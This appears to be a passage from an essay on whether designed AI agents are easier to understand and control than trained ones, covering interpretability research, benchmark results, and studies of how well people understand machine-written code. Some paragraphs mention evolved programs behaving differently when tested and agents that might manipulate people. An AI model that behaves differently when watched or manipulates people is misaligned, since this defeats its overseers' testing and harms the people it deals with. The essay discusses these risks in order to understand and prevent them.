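| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

With programs, Astra won as many games at medium effort as it did at maximum effort without them. The programs also reduced the estimated cost per completed level from $4.00 to $3.40, whereas verification added cost in Rodionov's study. An explicit model may therefore be worth having even for an agent that could eventually manage without one.

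Part of the decline is an effect of the scoring, because two agents that both approach 100% can't stay far apart. The public ARC-AGI-3 games have reached this point. *Tycho* scored 100% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. *Memento 3* (2026), which also models each game as code, reached 100% with 7,518 actions. In *VISTA* (2026), the language model instead looks at pictures of the game, can look back at every earlier one, and reasons in ordinary language without having to write a program. According to *Kepler* (2026), *VISTA* scored 100% with Opus 5 in 7,542 actions. *Tycho* needed 6,641 with the same model, so a program may still save some actions, but the systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

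Longer tasks might show a larger benefit, because the agent has more to remember. Zeng and colleagues' system matched the median of the 50 best human players on MazeBench, a game that can take tens of thousands of moves. But all of the ARC-AGI-3 results come from games with exact rules and no randomness, where a single wrongly predicted square proves that the program needs fixing. In a kitchen or on a road, even a good model would constantly fail such a test, and the agent would need another way to distinguish harmless errors from errors that show the model is wrong.

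## Whether a designed agent can be understood

Design is slow, and in AI it has often produced weaker systems than search. Many of its advocates think it is worth the difficulty because people could understand the agents it produced. Flint's argument for this, in *Search versus design*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing may justify trust in a simple artifact, but people should trust a complex one only if they understand how it works.
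2. To understand a complex artifact, people have to divide it into parts that each have a simple and accurate description.
3. Designers create such parts as they work. Search selects only for performance, so by default it doesn't.
4. So design can produce complex artifacts that people have good reason to trust, and search by itself can't.

Flint points to the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves new aircraft in the United States. The agency looks at test results but also relies on the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works.

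### Whether testing is enough

People trust many complex things that they don't understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still can't fully explain how they work, and companies hire accountants without knowing how their brains work. But in both cases people rely on a long record of earlier patients or accountants. A new AI agent has a short record, and its next version may behave differently.

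A short record can't rule out rare failures. Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of failing any one trial. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

which is about 5% when *pn* = 3. So 1,000 trials without a failure are good evidence that the agent fails less than about three times in 1,000. This may be enough for a spam filter. But aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340 years without such a failure.

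Engineers can better estimate how often a system will fail if they know its parts. If an aircraft has two pumps, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and either can do the job alone, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Engineers can feasibly measure each pump's failure rate by testing it separately. The calculation assumes that nothing can disable both pumps at once, and engineers can check this only if they know how the pumps connect to the rest of the aircraft.

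Tests also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the agent. Thompson's evolved circuit began to fail when the room got cooler than during the experiment, and Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to behave differently when he tested them. Flint's first premise therefore seems right for agents whose rare failures would be disasters. It is too strong for agents whose mistakes do little harm, or when someone can check every answer.

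### What researchers have found inside trained networks

Search sometimes produces parts with simple descriptions even though nobody asked for them. Flint discusses work by Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) on individual neurons in an image-recognition network. They found curve detectors that combined into circle detectors, and a car detector that drew on detectors for wheels and windows. Flint finds this exciting but notes that years of work have explained only fragments of networks that label single images.

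For a much smaller network, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, gave a complete explanation. They trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. A programmer would write this in Python as `(a + b) % 12`. The network had instead learned to treat each number as an angle. On the clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°, and turning through both gives 420°, which is a full circle plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network added the angles with trigonometric identities such as

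$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

The network did this with waves of several frequencies at once. The researchers checked their explanation by comparing it with the network's weights and activity, and by removing particular frequencies from its calculations.

Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed much messier, because they appeared to use every possible frequency. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this came from using a form of Fourier analysis suited to addition. A form suited to multiplication revealed a simple method, in which the network turns multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. For example, if we keep only remainders after division by 7, 6 equals 3³ and 4 equals 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁷, which leaves a remainder of 3, as does 6 × 4.

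A network can therefore look incomprehensible because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. Mathematicians had worked out the right terms for modular arithmetic long before anyone trained a network on it, but nobody has a comparable theory of what happens in a kitchen. An explanation of one network may also fail to apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier studies in which changing the training settings produced different circuits for the same addition task, although it argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them all.

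Developers can also change what the search selects for. Flint discusses computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that developers should, from the start, train models people can read, such as short lists of if–then rules. A finite dataset can't single out one best model, so many different models will do almost equally well, and she expects at least one of them to be readable. Flint agrees with much of this but doesn't think a readable model has to be simple. For example, a 3D printer is hard to understand by looking at it but easy to understand with an accurate manual.

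The manual has to describe the real mechanism. A 2017 project that trained medical networks so that a decision tree would approximate their answers disappointed Flint. The tree's answer differed from the network's in 10–15% of test cases, and in those cases the tree was no help. Even when the answers matched, the tree didn't show how the network had reached its answer.

Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a network's weights to be zero. On simple tasks, the part of the network that performed the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary network with a similar training loss. Performance fell sharply when the researchers disabled only that part. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such networks can be explained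 individually, which is not true of ordinary networks. However, a weight can do different things in different circuits, so an explanation that holds for one kind of text may not hold for another. Sparse networks have also needed perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train as ordinary networks of similar ability.

Large language models are much harder to understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of the company's models. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represented Texas before it produced "Austin". Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

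Flint is therefore right that search doesn't aim at describable parts, but search produces more of them than his comparison with tangled Python programs suggests. Researchers can find some of these parts afterwards, though they are still far from being able to take apart a whole language model as a mechanic can take apart a car.

### Labels and learned content

A designed agent has the same problem if it learns its world model, because the model would contain the unlabelled entries that worried Byrnes. Mayer suggested several ways to control such an agent. If people knew how it stored concepts, they could have it find the smallest set a task requires and restrict it to that set, which might leave it unable to think about manipulating people. If they understood its planner, they could make the agent less capable by limiting the depth of its tree search. And if the learned model were a program,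 they could prove things about it or automatically rewrite it as an equivalent, more readable program.

Byrnes rejected all of these suggestions. He said the best way to invent a better solar cell includes getting people to fund experiments, so concepts about influencing people are useful even for a technical task. Nobody knows how deep a tree search has to go before it finds dangerous plans, and a dangerous plan might be shorter than the intended one. Proofs about the code wouldn't show what the agent will do in the real world, because the proof doesn't include the real world. Rewriting the program would make an incomprehensible model only slightly easier to understand.

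Mayer used modular arithmetic to argue that the form of a solution affects how easy it is to understand. If a programmer copied the network's Fourier method into Python, the result would be harder to understand than the obvious program, even though both give the same answers. Byrnes replied that the obvious program has no unlabelled parameters, and that any agent able to do a real job would need some. He proposed instead comparing two image classifiers, a network with 100 million weights and a program with five million lines of code and a million meaningless variable names. He thought the program would be easier to understand, but not by much.

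Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that readable labels don't make a model interpretable. He considers a small diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. Replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings would make the diagram harder to read but wouldn't change any of the calculations. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its symbols correspond to in the world, and a label doesn't establish that. He argues that checking whether a node called "tree" tracks trees is as hard as checking whether a neuron does.

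In a comment on that post, Byrnes agreed with the main point but thought the title was too strong. A model that needs five unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to understand than one that needs 5,000 for the same job, but if the two models need a trillion and a quadrillion, people can't understand either.

Wentworth's argument works well for labels that someone attaches to a learned model and hopes are correct, but less well for labels that programmers write together with the code. If a programmer writes a function that reads a rain gauge and stores the result as "rain", anyone can trace the label to the gauge. Size alone doesn't make a system impossible to understand. As Flint points out, people have built search engines with billions of lines of code. Byrnes's five million lines are hard to read mainly because nobody chose the names or the divisions between parts with a reader in mind.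 Mayer's plan depends on a learner that makes those choices well.

Even a readable model might not make an agent safe. Byrnes argued that the difference between advising people and manipulating them has little to do with the format of an agent's knowledge. He compared Mayer to someone who expects learning string theory to reveal how to build a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is too strong, because physicists have a well-tested law that rules out perpetual motion, and nobody has a similar law about controlling AI. But it is fair to ask Mayer which properties he would impose on the learned model and how they would prevent manipulation. Mayer replied that understanding the system would make such solutions easier to notice.

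### Reading only the world model

AI alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) that people might not need to understand the whole agent. Reading its world model would be enough, even if its plans and values stayed hidden. If people could find the model's concept of doing what an instruction's author meant, they could discard the rest of the agent and train a new policy to aim at that concept, or perhaps write a planner by hand.

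He gives two reasons to think people could read the world model. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world makes some concepts useful to almost any learner. If so, an AI system should arrive at many of the concepts people use, such as that of a tree. The second is that many other parts of the agent have to use the world model, so its contents need a consistent format. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole model without deciphering each concept separately.

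Ruthenis acknowledges evidence against this picture. Researchers can edit a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model answers questions about the tower accordingly, but doesn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Similarly, changing a fact about cheese doesn't change what the model outputs about particular cheeses. This suggests the model doesn't keep everything about a subject in one place. Ruthenis suspects that researchers haven't yet found the unified model, or that only more capable systems will need one. He may be right, but both explanations make the idea hard to test on current systems.

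Commenters on his essay doubted that reading the model would be as useful as he hopes. One pointed out that an agent may have several overlapping versions of a concept, and that its training affects which ones it learns. Another expected people to find reliable representations of chairs, but not of human values. A third said that understanding any one concept requires that a natural version of it exists, that the agent has learned that version accurately, and that people can grasp it.

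His proposal gives a reason to design a separate world model even if it doesn't improve an agent's performance. If the world model is spread through the same weights as the old policy, nobody can remove it and give it a new policy. If it were separate, people would know which part to remove, though they would still have to find the right concept in it.

### Whether efficiency would make agents harder to govern

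Byrnes also thinks success could make matters worse. In his reply to Mayer, he argued that if designed agents need as little computation as he expects, far more people will be able to run them, and governments would find the agents much harder to control. He thinks general AI may even be possible on a single consumer graphics card. A designed agent would probably also learn from less data, so there might be less time between the first clumsy general systems and very powerful ones.

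Mayer agreed that this was a danger and said anyone with working code should try extremely hard not to leak it. This is a weak answer, because secrecy doesn't stop another group from making the same discovery, and a group that knows the goal is achievable may try harder. Mayer also argued that understanding intelligence would clearly help with safety research. Byrnes replied that publishing the source code of a dangerous superintelligence would also help safety researchers but would still be a disaster.

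The objection depends on Byrnes's untested estimate of how much computation design would save. It also applies to any large improvement in efficiency, including one that comes from search. But designed agents are supposed to be efficient as well as understandable, so their advocates can't claim the efficiency without accepting this risk.

### Automating design

Flint saw a different difficulty, that developers will be tempted to use effective systems they have no good reason to trust, because search improves as computers get faster while design goes only as fast as people can think. Some safety researchers try to make search produce trustworthy systems, and others try to work out a theory of intelligence by hand. Flint proposed automating design so that it could also use more computation.

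An automated designer would have to produce a simple, accurate description along with each artifact. Flint thought the designer should write the description while building the artifact, because it could then reject parts that were hard to describe. Fitting a description to a finished artifact is much harder. He suggested starting either from existing search methods or from a close study of how engineers work. He found factorisation, the division of tangled code into parts, the most mysterious step.

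Coding agents now divide programs into functions, choose names and write documentation, and they can do more of this if someone pays for more computation. They learned how from human code, without anyone first solving the problem of factorisation. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) examined 5,027 Python files from 591 sets of changes that coding agents had proposed, and found that more than 90% of the language constructs were basic, much as in changes that people proposed. But a program can be hard to follow even if each line is easy to understand.

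Experiments suggest that people understand machine-written code less well than their own. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used a coding agent that edited their files, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their website's code. When they had to add features without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot users, despite starting from better code.

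Good structure helped students understand the program, but it wasn't enough on its own. Some said that comments and separate functions made it easier to see where to add a feature, but one of them added that the whole program was harder to understand because they hadn't read all of it. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who accepted them automatically, but still less than the chatbot group did on average. About half the questions tested students' recall of their code, so the study shows what they had learned while working, not how much they could have worked out by reading the code.

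*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested code reading more directly by planting faults in short pieces of Java. The 35 participants each wrote one piece themselves, produced another with a language model's help, and first saw a third during the test.

| Code | Faults found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
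| Produced with a language model | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Some of the difference came from memory. Participants said they recognised 59% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the code they had produced with the model. Several admitted they had barely checked the model's code, and one called this "a problem for my future self". Using the model saved participants about ten minutes of programming.

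The unseen code is the most relevant case for trust in machine-written programs, because most people who rely on a program didn't help write it. Finding two thirds of the faults in four minutes is encouraging, since nobody could do that by reading the weights of a neural network. But each piece was a single method, and a real program may have thousands. Another coding agent may not be able to do the checking instead, because *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that these agents can also struggle to understand code.

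These results show a gap in Flint's proposal. Programmers who divide up their own code learn how it works in the process. A machine can divide the code into good parts and describe them accurately without anyone learning how it works, so people still have to read the parts and descriptions. Automation makes writing programs much faster but speeds up human reading far less.

Reading a program carefully may not be enough to understand an agent, because the program may be only part of the agent. Each program that Lou and colleagues evolved for one-player games is the whole player, so someone who understands the program understands the player. Most coding agents, however, call a language model again whenever something unexpected happens, and what they do next depends on weights that nobody can read.
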